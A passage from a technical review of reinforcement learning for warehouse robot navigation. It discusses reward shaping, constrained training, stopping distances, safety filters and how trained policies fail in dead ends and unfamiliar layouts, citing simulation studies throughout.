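| Drives into the rack | 2.0 | 8.2 |

The progress term as used wrongly ranks an endless wait above a detour that ends in delivery. The detour loses most of its points early, while the robot is moving away from the goal, and regains them late, when discounting has reduced their value. The theorem's form restores the right order, but the delivery scores only 0.2 points more than the endless wait, the same gap as under the bare reward with no hint. The original term does less harm on shorter detours, and Amir and colleagues' policies did succeed in training, but nothing in the formula leads a robot out of a deep dead end.

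The literature on reward shaping often uses the word "safe", but Knox and colleagues point out that it means only that shaping does not change which policy is best. If the original reward makes a 35% crash risk worth taking, a reward shaped according to the theorem does too.

The theorem is also silent about what happens on the way to the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO on small grid mazes, where the learner sees only the few squares around it. In one maze a strip of lava with a single gap lies between start and goal, and a step into the lava ends the episode. They trained ten policies with each version of the reward:

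- With reward only for arrival, the policies died in 22.5% of episodes during the first 500,000 steps and ended with an average success rate of 76%.
- With a hint in the theorem's form based on straight-line distance, they died in 53.3% of early episodes and ended at 61%.
- With the same form based on the shortest walkable path, they died in 28.9% of early episodes and ended at 93%.
- With a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance and no charge for going back, none of the ten learned the task. None of ten more learned a similar maze without lava.

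The potential explains the early deaths. It is negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it must be zero, and falling into lava ends the episode. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earns an immediate shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The difference cancels out over the full episode, as the theorem requires, but a policy that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward. These deaths only use up computing time in a simulator, but they would be real collisions if a physical robot kept learning in a building.

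The advantage of the shortest-path hint makes sense for warehouses, where straight lines mostly run through racks, and the hint needs a map only during training. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the learner's view in the maze without lava, three of ten policies with this hint got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers could not find the cause. Their mazes are 9 squares by 9 and their policies have no memory, so the percentages are weak evidence about a warehouse.

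The original theorem covers only a fixed potential, so it doesn't apply when teams change the hint during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes this limit in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of twelve families of adaptive methods.

### Limits that hold on average

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on collisions can take them out of the reward and set a limit instead. This is constrained RL. At each step the simulator returns a reward r and a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the training problem becomes

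maximise E[Σr] subject to E[Σc] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes and d is the budget. One common method gives the policy the combined score r − λc and adjusts λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises when collisions exceed the budget and falls when they are below it. This adjusts the collision penalty automatically, so nobody has to guess the figure of 15,900. Other methods build the limit into each update of the network. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the main ones and finds that they all constrain an average.

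A limit of 0.01 collisions per mission on average allows up to 50 collisions a day at a site that runs 5,000 missions a day. To get down to one collision a year, the site would need a limit of about one in 1.8 million missions. Confirming that rate would take about 5.5 million clean missions, by the same statistical rule under which 3,000 clean trips show a rate below one in a thousand.

The average also doesn't show how the collisions are distributed. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost budget of 25 per episode that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. In a warehouse, all 50 daily collisions might happen on the 250 missions that cross one blind junction. The chance of a collision on those missions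 would be one in five, and safer aisles elsewhere would not protect the people who work beside the junction.

Some methods offer a high-probability guarantee that can apply to average cost rather than to each run, which a site manager might not expect. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the guarantee is that, with high probability, every policy chosen during training keeps its average cost within the limit. Any single run may still exceed the limit.

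Second, if training discounts costs at γ = 0.99, as it does rewards, a collision at step 460 counts as less than 0.01 of a collision. A policy that crashed just after step 460 on every mission would therefore meet a budget of 0.01. At ten steps a second, the iw.hub reaches step 460 after 46 seconds. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how far a discounted constraint can differ from a limit on the probability of failure. The gap grows with the length of the mission and closes as γ approaches 1. The paper also derives a correction, which cuts the risk allowed per step to about a twentieth for a 450-step mission at γ = 0.99.

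Some stricter formulations limit the probability of exceeding the budget. Others count the remaining budget as part of the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a threshold that each command has to meet while the robot is running. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the average with a condition on the state at every time step. Software must be able to check this condition at each step, and for a moving vehicle the obvious choice is whether it can still stop.

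### Stopping distance and the blind corner

A robot that spots an obstacle travels on at full speed v for its reaction time t, then brakes at a deceleration a. The distance it covers is

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², travels 0.45 m before it brakes and 0.75 m while braking, so it needs 1.2 m to stop. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the robot needs 1.9 m in total at 2 m/s and 0.6 m at 1 m/s.

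If a rack corner lets the robot see just 1.0 m of its path, it has to be able to stop within 1.0 m. Solving the formula for v gives a top speed of 1.34 m/s, and that is for an obstacle that stands still. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers ground too, until the robot has stopped:

| Robot speed | Sight needed, stationary obstacle | Sight needed, worker approaching at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
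| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.9 m | 4.4 m |

With 1.0 m of sight and a worker walking straight at the robot, the speed limit drops from 1.34 m/s to about 0.38 m/s, a quarter of walking pace. Few sites would accept that at every crossing, but a worker on a cross aisle rarely walks directly at the robot. The true limit lies between the two figures and depends on the width of the aisles and the paths the robot and worker take.

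The inputs matter as much as the formula. If a heavy load or a dusty floor reduces braking to 1.0 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop instead of 1.2 m. The reaction time also has to include the wait for the next decision. A policy that chooses commands once a second, as in the TurtleBot3 experiment on anticipating other robots, may add a full second to the reaction time and so 1.5 m to the stopping distance at that speed.

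This limit applies to every controller, learned or classical, because it follows from the motion of the vehicle. Engineers have turned it into rules for explicit planners. In *SEAMLiS* (2026), a method for teams of exploring robots with a limited field of view, each robot must bring the first unseen point on its path into view while it still has enough distance to brake fully. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a planner for cars always keeps a fallback ready, which is to brake fully after one planning cycle of delay. It checks whether hidden traffic could have reached the car's stopping position by the time the car stops. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) focuses on the edge of the hidden area, where an obstacle typically poses the greatest threat.

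A trained policy could learn to slow down at the end of a rack, where readings from neighbouring lidar beams jump from near to far, but the training problem doesn't require it to. A designer who wants a speed limit to hold there has to enforce it outside the network.

### Filters between the policy and the motors

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks every command. The most common design rests on a control barrier function. An engineer writes down a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then accepts a command only if h does not fall too fast:

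rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

Take a robot driving straight at a rack, with a required margin of 0.5 m, so that h is the distance to the rack minus 0.5. The rate of change of h is minus the speed, so the condition becomes

speed ≤ k × (distance − 0.5)

With k = 1 per second, the filter allows 1.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and nothing at 0.5 m. If the policy commands 1.2 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. Away from obstacles, it leaves the command unchanged. In two dimensions, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) stresses that it does so whatever controller produced the command. The filter can therefore treat a neural network as a black box.

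The guarantee is a theorem that a robot never leaves the safe set if it starts inside it and its every command meets the condition. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* gives a version for vehicles in which the command changes the acceleration and affects the position only a step later. The filter then has to track how fast h is changing as well as h itself. The simple example has the same problem. With k = 2, the rule would allow 1.5 m/s at 0.75 m from the margin and would then require braking at 3 m/s², twice what the robot above can do, so the robot would hit the margin even though the inequality is correct.

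The guarantees depend on assumptions, the first of which is that a permitted command always exists. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning* states that its theorem requires this at every step and acknowledges that it has not been proved for the hand-written barriers. For example, if a worker walks towards the robot from the front while a pallet is close behind it, one constraint requires the robot to reverse and another forbids it. No command satisfies both, so the software has to break one of them.

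The second assumption is that h describes the real floor. A pallet that overhangs above the plane of the laser scanner is not in h. Designers have to make the robot more cautious to allow for obstacles it cannot see yet. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses one barrier to keep a distance from known obstacles and another to keep a stopping margin from unmapped space. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) deals with hidden obstacles that move. It assumes a top speed for them and expands the region each might occupy at that speed, with an extra radius for the robot's size and sensing errors. The guarantee no longer applies if the engineer sets the top speed for walking workers and a forklift comes round the corner, but setting it for forklifts makes the robot move slowly past every rack, for the reason shown in the table of sight distances.

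Safety filters can also use reachability analysis, which works out in advance every state from which a collision is unavoidable. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning* reports that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the robot. A predictive filter plans a short stretch of safe motion at every step, so it needs more computation while the robot drives than a barrier filter, which solves a single small optimisation problem.

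A shield is a filter that an algorithm builds from a logical rule written by an engineer, such as "at every step, no collision". It replaces any action that would break the rule. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested shielding on a simple two-dimensional navigation task. They trained more than 250 policies with PPO and took the best five, none of which had collided in 100 test runs. An exhaustive check still found inputs on which each of the five would collide. In a further test, the five collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without the shield and did not collide at all with it.

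The shield overrode 5% to 11% of their actions. Checking every action made the controller 31 to 40 times slower. That slowdown may not matter for a tiny network, but a policy that issues 15 commands a second has only 67 milliseconds for each. Corsi and colleagues propose switching the shield on only in situations where they have not proved the network safe.

Neither kind of filter guarantees that the robot reaches its goal. Suppose the goal is directly behind a long rack and the policy steers straight for it. As the robot nears the rack, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the rack and leaves the part that runs along it, so the robot slides sideways until the goal is directly across the rack. The whole command then points into the rack, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes it a little to either side, it returns to the same spot. The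 robot is stuck even though the filter works correctly and the collision count stays at zero.

Control theorists call such a spot an undesired equilibrium. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists it among the known side effects of barrier filters, along with endless loops and paths that wander off without limit. Round obstacles cause less trouble than racks, but they can trap a robot too. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example in which a robot with a simple controller and a filter has to get past a single circular obstacle, and from some starting points it gets stuck on the obstacle's edge. No tuning of this type of controller removes the sticking point altogether. At best, tuning makes it unstable, so that any small disturbance frees the robot. Training the controller with the filter in place achieved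 this, and every simulated run then reached the goal.

When the obstacle is a rack, changing the command that reaches the filter is a more reliable fix. A classical planner with a map can give the policy an intermediate goal at the end of the aisle, so the straight line to the goal no longer runs through the shelves.

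## Training experiments: collisions that persist, loops and dead ends

Even when a reward function ranks every behaviour correctly, training may not find the best one. To measure the shortfall, researchers train and test a policy in the same kind of simulated environment, so that its failures cannot be due to an unfamiliar building.

### One robot and three obstacles

Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, deliberately made the problem easy. Their simulated robot had no inertia, so it reached any commanded speed up to 2 m/s instantly, and it received a new command ten times a second. It had to stay near the centre of a 3 by 3 m square while avoiding three round obstacles, each 1 m across, that moved towards random destinations in the square at up to 1 m/s.

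At each step the robot lost one point per metre from the centre, plus 500 points times its overlap with an obstacle, where 1 means complete overlap. A hard collision, meaning an overlap of more than 20%, therefore loses over 100 points in a single step, whereas staying 2 m from the centre forever loses only 50 points in total with a discount factor of 0.96. Many published reward functions fail this kind of check, but here the robot never gains by ramming an obstacle. It can still gain from light touches, and Andersson and Doherty expected some.

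The robot was trained with PPO in five runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and every random choice during training. The policies learned quickly when the obstacles stayed in fixed places, but needed at least ten times as much experience with moving obstacles and random starting positions. After 40 million steps, more than 1,100 hours of simulated driving, some runs seemed stuck and others were still improving very slowly. Hard collisions stayed at 6 to 12 an hour. Longer runs of up to 120 million steps, with more cautious settings, reduced the rate only slightly.

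Networks trained by imitation had already handled harder versions of the task, so a safe policy probably existed. Andersson and Doherty therefore looked for the fault in the training and ran two smaller experiments.

One experiment tested exploration noise, the random variation in PPO's commands. A finished policy needs very little of it, because a random swerve beside an obstacle can cause a collision. The robot had to stop as close as possible to an obstacle that covered its goal. When it moved exactly as commanded, the policy learned about as fast with low noise as with high noise, and low noise gave a higher final reward. When its motion was slightly random, low noise slowed learning severely, probably because the disturbances hid the effect of small changes in the command. PPO has to reduce the noise to become precise, but when the robot's motion is unpredictable, this also slows the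 learning it needs to avoid collisions.

The other experiment concerned local minima, where every small change to a policy makes it worse although a very different behaviour would be better. Andersson and Doherty started the robot next to a local minimum, with plenty of exploration noise and a long planning horizon, and four of five runs settled in it. They chose the starting point to provoke this, so the result does not show how often ordinary training fails.

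### What cheaper experience changed

Simulated driving takes much less computing than it did in 2019. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), Jestel, Bach and colleagues, mostly from the German logistics institute Fraunhofer IML, trained policies with PPO in 4,096 parallel simulations for 100 million steps per run. They used programs that generate new maps of four types. The robot could drive at up to 3 m/s, and an episode ended in failure if it collided or did not arrive within 51.2 seconds. The table gives the results for policies tested on 1,000 maps of the type they had trained on, averaged over three runs.

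| Map type | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor with scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Irregular corridors | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Tile-built layouts, including warehouses | 93.4% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Mazes | 75.1% | 2.8% | 22.1% |

Outside the mazes, these results look good, but they would not rule out the policies that worried Andersson and Doherty. Episodes in the 2019 experiment lasted 12.8 seconds, so 0.1 to 0.2 hard collisions a minute means a hard collision in about 2% to 4% of episodes. If only hard collisions counted as failures, a policy that they considered unsafe would succeed in 96% to 98% of episodes. Even the 0.5% collision rate on the open floor would mean 25 collisions a day at a site that runs 5,000 missions daily. The test maps are harsher than most warehouses, though, with gaps between obstacles as narrow as half a metre.

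Only the robot moves on these maps, and Andersson and Doherty's policies also learned quickly when the obstacles stood still. With FlashNav, Wang and colleagues brought all ten training runs for every robot to 100% success on the training map, but that map had no moving obstacles either. Moving obstacles remain harder. The *NavRL++* policy, which trained among them, still failed in about 6% of runs with simulated faults.

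### Where the last collisions come from

One source of collisions is that a penalty for contact is silent about near misses. It costs the robot nothing to pass 1 cm from a rack instead of 1 m, and the closer path is usually shorter. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not sense. With a penalty only for contact, the arm's closest approach to a pillar was 9.6 mm. Hao then added a penalty that starts 8 cm from the surface and grows as the arm comes closer:

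penalty ∝ ((0.08 − clearance) / 0.08)²

This raised the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm and lengthened the path by about 19%. The term does not have the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged, and Hao intended it to change that policy. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger worked poorly, producing a margin in only one or two of ten runs. The figures do not carry over to a vehicle with lidar, which can detect its obstacles, but the gap in the reward is the same. A robot that has learned to skim past racks has no clearance left for a measurement error or a pallet that sticks out.

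Learning can also slow because most simulators end the episode at the first collision and move the robot elsewhere, so the policy gets little practice in the narrow places where it fails. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the robot collide twice before the reset, penalising each collision. Averaged over ten runs, the success rate on the training map rose from 93% to 96%, with any collision in the test counting as a failure. The policy also reached 50%, 70% and 80% success in at least 36.7% fewer training steps. Allowing 50 collisions made the policy worse than resetting at the first one, apparently because a robot stuck against a wall fills the stored experience with copies of the same crash. *SEA-Nav* (2026) uses a related method on a four-legged robot, restarting it from a state just before the collision so that it can practise the difficult decision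 again.

Safety filters can hide the same situations from the policy. If a filter corrects every command during training, the policy never experiences what its own commands would have caused. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes that the policy's own command drive the simulated robot, with the filter's version used only as a reference to learn from. The policy was then run without a filter on a humanoid among moving obstacles. For a warehouse vehicle, the objection matters if the filter is removed in service, because the policy will then face situations it did not meet in training. If the filter stays on, training has already covered those it will face.

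### Why a robot drives into the same dead end twice

Suppose three racks form a U, with the open side towards the robot and the goal behind the closed end. The robot drives in because that reduces its distance to the goal. At the back it turns round and drives out, then turns towards the goal again and reaches its original entry point at the same heading and speed. A policy without memory receives the same input and gives the same command, so the robot drives back in. It repeats this loop until time runs out or something on the floor changes. Exploration noise may break the loop during training, but engineers usually switch it off before they test or deploy the policy. Some reward functions also give more reward for looping than for taking the detour, as the dead-end aisle calculation showed.

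Jestel and colleagues drove a physical robot through a small maze. Its policy received only the last three scans, a fraction of a second of history. The robot entered a dead end, came out, headed for the goal, entered the same dead end again and never arrived. With a policy that included a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network layer that carries a summary of the past from step to step, the robot entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then drove to the goal.

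In simulated mazes, the GRU raised the success rate from 70.3% to 81.0%. Giving the policy the directions of the next five half-metre segments of a classical planner's path instead raised it to 98.8%, and adding the GRU as well gave no further benefit. All four policies in this comparison were trained with a reward for progress along the planned path, including those that did not receive the path as input. That reward alone did not help in the mazes, where an otherwise similar policy rewarded for straight-line progress reached 76.7%.

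Jestel and colleagues attribute their policies' advantage over a classical controller to learned speed control. The classical controller followed the same planned path and succeeded in 96.8% of episodes at 1 m/s but only 24.9% at 2 m/s, averaged over all four map types. It was a weak baseline at 2 m/s because it held its speed constant, whereas Nav2's regulated pure pursuit controller slows down for corners. The experiment shows that speed control matters, but not that it has to be learned.

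A network can also lose track of where walls are as the robot moves, which matters in dead ends. If a wall is 2 m ahead and the robot turns 90 degrees left, the wall is now 2 m to its right. A map handles this automatically, while a recurrent network has to learn how remembered positions shift with every movement. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, found that standard recurrent networks remember the order of events well but struggle to combine views from different positions. A memory unit redesigned for this task improved long-range navigation by 23.5% over standard units, and by 105% over a policy that received a stack of past observations.

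Some dead ends are too narrow for a robot to turn around in. *MAER-Nav* (2025) reports that learned policies typically fail in such spaces because they rarely learn to reverse. It addresses this by converting successful forward drives into artificial examples of reversing. However, reversing needs a rear sensor. Jestel and colleagues limited reverse speed to 0.5 m/s because their policy had no sensor data from a 90-degree sector behind the robot.

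### A hand-written way out

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local-Minimum Escaper*, leave the driving policy unchanged and give it a different goal. Their program uses no map. At each decision it places random candidate points within lidar range and scores them on six criteria:

- distance from the candidate to the final goal
- how far the robot would have to turn
- whether the straight path to the candidate is clear
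- whether the path from there to the goal looks clear, assuming that unseen space is empty
- closeness to the end of the obstacle that blocks the goal
- whether the path crosses the robot's last eight positions

The fifth criterion leads the robot out of U-shaped obstacles. The program groups scan points into one obstacle when the gaps between them are too narrow for the robot, finds the nearer end of that obstacle and favours points just beyond it. The robot then drives to the best candidate, even if this takes it away from the goal. To stop the robot switching back and forth between subgoals, the program keeps the current one until the robot reaches it or another scores clearly better. Gu and colleagues wrote the criteria by hand and used an optimiser to tune the weights, which took about 1.5 hours.

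They tested it on 100 difficult maps from BARN, the benchmark of cluttered courses, with two existing local planners.

| Local planner | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 71.3% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| Learned planner with the escaper | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Dynamic window planner alone | 60.7% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| Dynamic window planner with the escaper | 86.0% | 13.0% | 1.0% |

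With the learned planner, timeouts fell by 16.5 points, while arrivals rose by 14.7 and collisions by 1.8. The rise in collisions is smaller than the spread between repeated tests of the learned planner alone, so it may be chance. It could also be real, because a robot that escapes a trap keeps driving through clutter and can hit something there.

The same learned planner reached 88.0% with 6.3% collisions when a classical planner supplied the route. The escaper adds little in a warehouse whose map is accurate. It is more useful when a newly parked row of pallets has turned an aisle into a dead end that the map doesn't show. However, it remembers only eight positions, which cover 1.6 seconds at the five decisions a second used in training, so the robot could still re-enter a trap that takes a minute to leave.

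### Which technique helps with which weakness

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, compared four families of remedies on one simulated robot. Each course was a 10 m run through dense obstacles. They trained most policies on 50 courses and tested them on 50 others from the same generator. They trained each variant three times with TD3, which reuses stored experience as SAC does.

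Memory clearly helped only when the robot had to anticipate how obstacles would move. In courses where two walls slid in opposite directions and the robot had to choose between passing and waiting, a GRU with a four-step history raised success from 67% to 82%. It did not help among small boxes that moved at random, where dodging at the last moment worked about as well. On static courses, the best memory network scored 68%, against 65% without memory, and its score fell to 46% when its history grew from four steps to eight.

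For safety, the study tested constrained training, which adjusts the collision penalty automatically. It also tested a model-based method, which learns to predict the effects of commands and uses those predictions to plan. The table shows the results on static courses, where a run fails if the robot collides or doesn't arrive within 80 seconds.

| Controller | Success rate | Average time of successful runs | Average time before failure |
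|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65% | 7.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Constrained training | 74% | 8.6 s | 16.2 s |
| Model-based planning | 70% | 24.7 s | 55.7 s |
| Classical dynamic window planner | 82% | 35.6 s | 62.7 s |

A long time before failure suggests that the robot hesitates or gets stuck instead of crashing early. By this measure the classical planner was safest, and it also succeeded most often, but it took nearly five times as long as the standard policy. Constrained training was the best compromise between the two. The model-based methods also failed at their main purpose, which is to learn from less data. After 500,000 steps, the best of them succeeded in 48% of runs, compared with 58% for standard training.

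Training on a wider variety of courses helped more than memory did. Success on the test courses rose from 43% with five training courses to 74% with 250. But no method solved all of its own training courses, and typical success on them was about 80%, although Xu and colleagues had checked that every course was solvable individually. Part of the failure therefore arises in training, not from unfamiliar courses.

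Jestel and colleagues later found the same modest benefit from memory, and showed that a planned route helps far more than memory on maps with dead ends. Wang and Zhang's work on resets suggests that some courses may have gone unsolved because of too little practice at the hard spots, though nobody has repeated the 2022 comparison with their method.

### One training run is one sample

The best memory network on Xu and colleagues' static courses, a Transformer with a four-step history, scored 33 ± 28% on the moving-wall courses. Three runs scoring 5%, 33% and 61%, for example, would give this result. With only three runs and such a wide spread, the true average could be almost anything, so the result is little help in judging whether Transformers suit the task. It does show that the same training recipe can produce both useful and useless policies.

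A thousand test episodes can measure one trained network's success rate to within about two points if that rate is near 90%, but they don't show how well another network trained the same way would do. *SRL-MPC* (2026), on controllers for groups of robots, follows the better practice of reporting the spread across three separately trained policies and the spread across episodes as two distinct figures. Its physical tests had only 20 paired trials, and a gain of 25 percentage points was still compatible with chance (p = 0.125).

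Some designs vary less between runs. In Jestel and colleagues' work, the average success rate varied by 1.4 points between runs without a planned path and by 0.4 points with one. This consistency matters in a warehouse because every retraining, for instance after a change of sensor, produces a new network, and the old network's safety record doesn't carry over to it. A team that trains several networks and keeps the best has to test it again on new tasks.

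### The limits of a familiar test world

Even a careful simulation can give a misleading comparison of policies. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, the Transformer and the memoryless policy were nearly tied on static courses, at 68% and 65%. On a physical robot in three static settings, the Transformer succeeded in seven of nine trials and the memoryless policy in two of nine. Nine trials per policy is a small sample, but the researchers suspect that memory looks less useful in simulation because simulated sensors and motion are more predictable than physical ones.

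The test simulation also leaves out everything the training simulation leaves out. If neither contains overhanging loads, a policy that cannot detect them is not penalized, however many episodes the team runs. Andersson and Doherty's obstacles were discs that moved at random and did not react to the robot. A picker may step aside, or stop because the robot has stopped, so a collision rate measured among these discs cannot be converted into a rate among people.

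## Experiments that change the layout

Warehouse layouts change when staff move racks for the peak season, swap docks or fill open floor with pallets, and a manufacturer may want to run one policy in many buildings. The usual test is a held-out layout, a floor plan not used in training. Layout generalisation failure means that a policy drives well on its training layouts but clearly worse on a held-out one, although the robot, sensors and simulated physics are the same. The size of the drop is the generalisation gap.

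Researchers measured such gaps in video games before they did in warehouses. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training on 500 computer-generated levels and testing on others, because skills began to carry over to new levels at about that number. Even with 500 levels, policies overfitted heavily in most of the games. In some games the gap was small only because the policies played badly on both training and test levels, so a small gap doesn't show that a policy is good.

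### Familiar building, new route

A learned policy can be tested on routes or whole buildings held back from training. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares the two tests in 24 simulated warehouses, which five experts built by hand with different aisles, storage densities and amounts of open floor. Forklifts, ground robots and workers move along preset paths and sometimes block the way. Each warehouse has four standard routes, and a run succeeds if the robot finishes within 2 m of the goal. The learned policies receive a depth image, the robot's position and heading, and the goal's position.

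Li and colleagues compared PPO with DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which the learner drives and a planner supplies the right command for the situations it gets into. They trained each method twice, once on warehouses 1 to 18 and once on all 24, then tested the four networks on the 24 standard routes in warehouses 19 to 24. No network had trained on those routes, but the two trained on all 24 warehouses had trained in those buildings.

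| Method | Training warehouses | Routes completed, of 24 | Collision ratio | Warning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | All 24 | 16 (66.7%) | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 1 to 18 | 10 (41.7%) | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| DAgger | All 24 | 11 (45.8%) | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| DAgger | 1 to 18 | 6 (25.0%) | 29.6% | 8.7% |

If finishing within 10 m counts as success, PPO's successes still fall from 18 routes to 14, so stopping slightly short doesn't explain the drop. The policy also failed on a third of the routes in buildings it had trained in.

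The size of the drop is uncertain. Li and colleagues call their results descriptive and say that attributing the gap to the buildings alone would require matched training budgets and repeated random seeds. The number of routes is also small. If the ten routes that PPO completed in unfamiliar buildings were all among the sixteen it completed in familiar ones, two equally good networks would differ this much about 3% of the time. If PPO completed one of the ten only in the unfamiliar buildings, the figure would be about 7%. Neither figure accounts for random variation between training runs, which can be large. The DAgger policy showed a similar drop and collisions rose for both policies, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

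The six test warehouses are also hard. Li and colleagues tested eleven general-purpose vision-language models in all 24 warehouses without training them for the task, and none completed any route in warehouse 21. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 11 of the 24 test routes, one more than the PPO policy that had not trained in those buildings. Much of PPO's advantage over the general-purpose models on these routes seems to have come from training in the same buildings.

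### Arriving after fifteen collisions

In *IndustryNav*, a collision stops the robot's movement but doesn't end the episode. The collision ratio is the share of forward moves in which the robot covers less than 95% of the commanded distance. The warning ratio is the share of camera frames in which something ahead is too close, meaning that at least 0.5% of the depth pixels in the robot's path are nearer than the commanded move plus 0.4 m.

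These measures catch behaviour that the success rate leaves out, but they are coarse. A robot that scrapes along one rack for ten moves scores ten collisions, the same as a robot that hits ten people. If a forklift strikes the robot while the robot is turning on the spot, the robot scores no collision, because only forward moves count.

Li and colleagues tested the same routes with the forklifts and workers frozen and then moving. PPO's success rate across all 96 routes fell only from 76.0% to 73.6%, while its collision and warning ratios both rose. On one route in warehouse 4, PPO reached the goal after 15 colliding moves, and the run counted as a success. The success rate would be lower if the first collision ended the run, as it should when the obstacle is a worker, but the paper doesn't give that figure. The 96-route results for PPO also contain an error somewhere. They list average progress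 towards the goal as 42%, but a run that arrives counts as full progress, so the average cannot be lower than the success rate.

The comparison planner uses A*, a classical search for the shortest path. It receives an overhead picture of the warehouse, marks the free floor, widens every obstacle by 0.6 m and searches a grid of 0.6 m cells. It completed all 96 routes with and without moving obstacles, but moving obstacles raised its collision ratio from 3.0% to 5.5% and its warning ratio from 0.3% to 10.0%. Few warehouse robots have the large advantage of an up-to-date overhead picture, so the completion rate shows only that every route was possible. The collisions suggest that knowing the layout isn't enough to avoid moving obstacles.

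The two learned policies failed in different ways. DAgger mostly got stuck. Stalls at an obstacle made up 39% of its failures, and another 37% showed little net progress. PPO more often wandered. About a quarter of its failures occurred on indirect routes, and another quarter occurred close to the goal or while drifting away from it. In one run, it crossed most of warehouse 18, repeatedly hit clutter near the target, and finished 2.21 m away, just outside the limit.

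### A policy that fits one size of hall

Buildings differ in many ways at once, so these results don't show which feature of a new building hurts performance. Wilson (2026) varied the features one at a time in *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa. The simulated robot is a sphere with 24 lidar beams.

Wilson first trained a policy to cross an empty 5 m square, using 50,000 steps of DDPG, the forerunner of TD3. All 100 test runs ended against a wall after 50 steps, and recordings showed the robot moving unstably, with no tendency towards the goal. The reward subtracted 0.1 points per metre of remaining distance at every step and 100 points for a collision. Without discounting, a crash lost 121 points, while standing still for the full 500 steps would have lost about 212. With a discount factor of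 0.99, standing still scores better than crashing, so the reward can't fully explain the failure. Wilson also points to the short training.

The next reward gave 100 points for arrival, subtracted only 15 for a collision, and added smaller terms for progress and for distance from the walls. The robot reached the goal in 50.5% of runs and collided in all of them, because it rushed into the goal zone and hit the wall. A third version gave 150 points for arrival, subtracted 120 for a collision, and added a penalty that grew as the robot got closer to a wall, starting at 0.55 m. With this reward, TD3 and SAC both arrived every time without a collision. But Wilson had changed the algorithm, the reward and the arena together, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward, and the arena was still empty.

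Both algorithms succeeded in practically every test with two obstacles in a 10 m arena, so those tests did not distinguish them either. Their results differed when the arena was changed.

| Change from the training arena | SAC success | TD3 success |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed obstacles instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m arena instead of 10 m | 100% | 0% |
| Moving obstacles twice as fast | 73% | 79% |
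| Obstacles in other places | 100% | 0% |

The two policies looked equal on the training floor but behaved quite differently when the layout changed, and neither coped with two extra obstacles. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that the episodes within a test were nearly identical, so each test may amount to little more than one trial. Wilson chose SAC on this evidence but cautions that four scenarios are too few to rank the algorithms.

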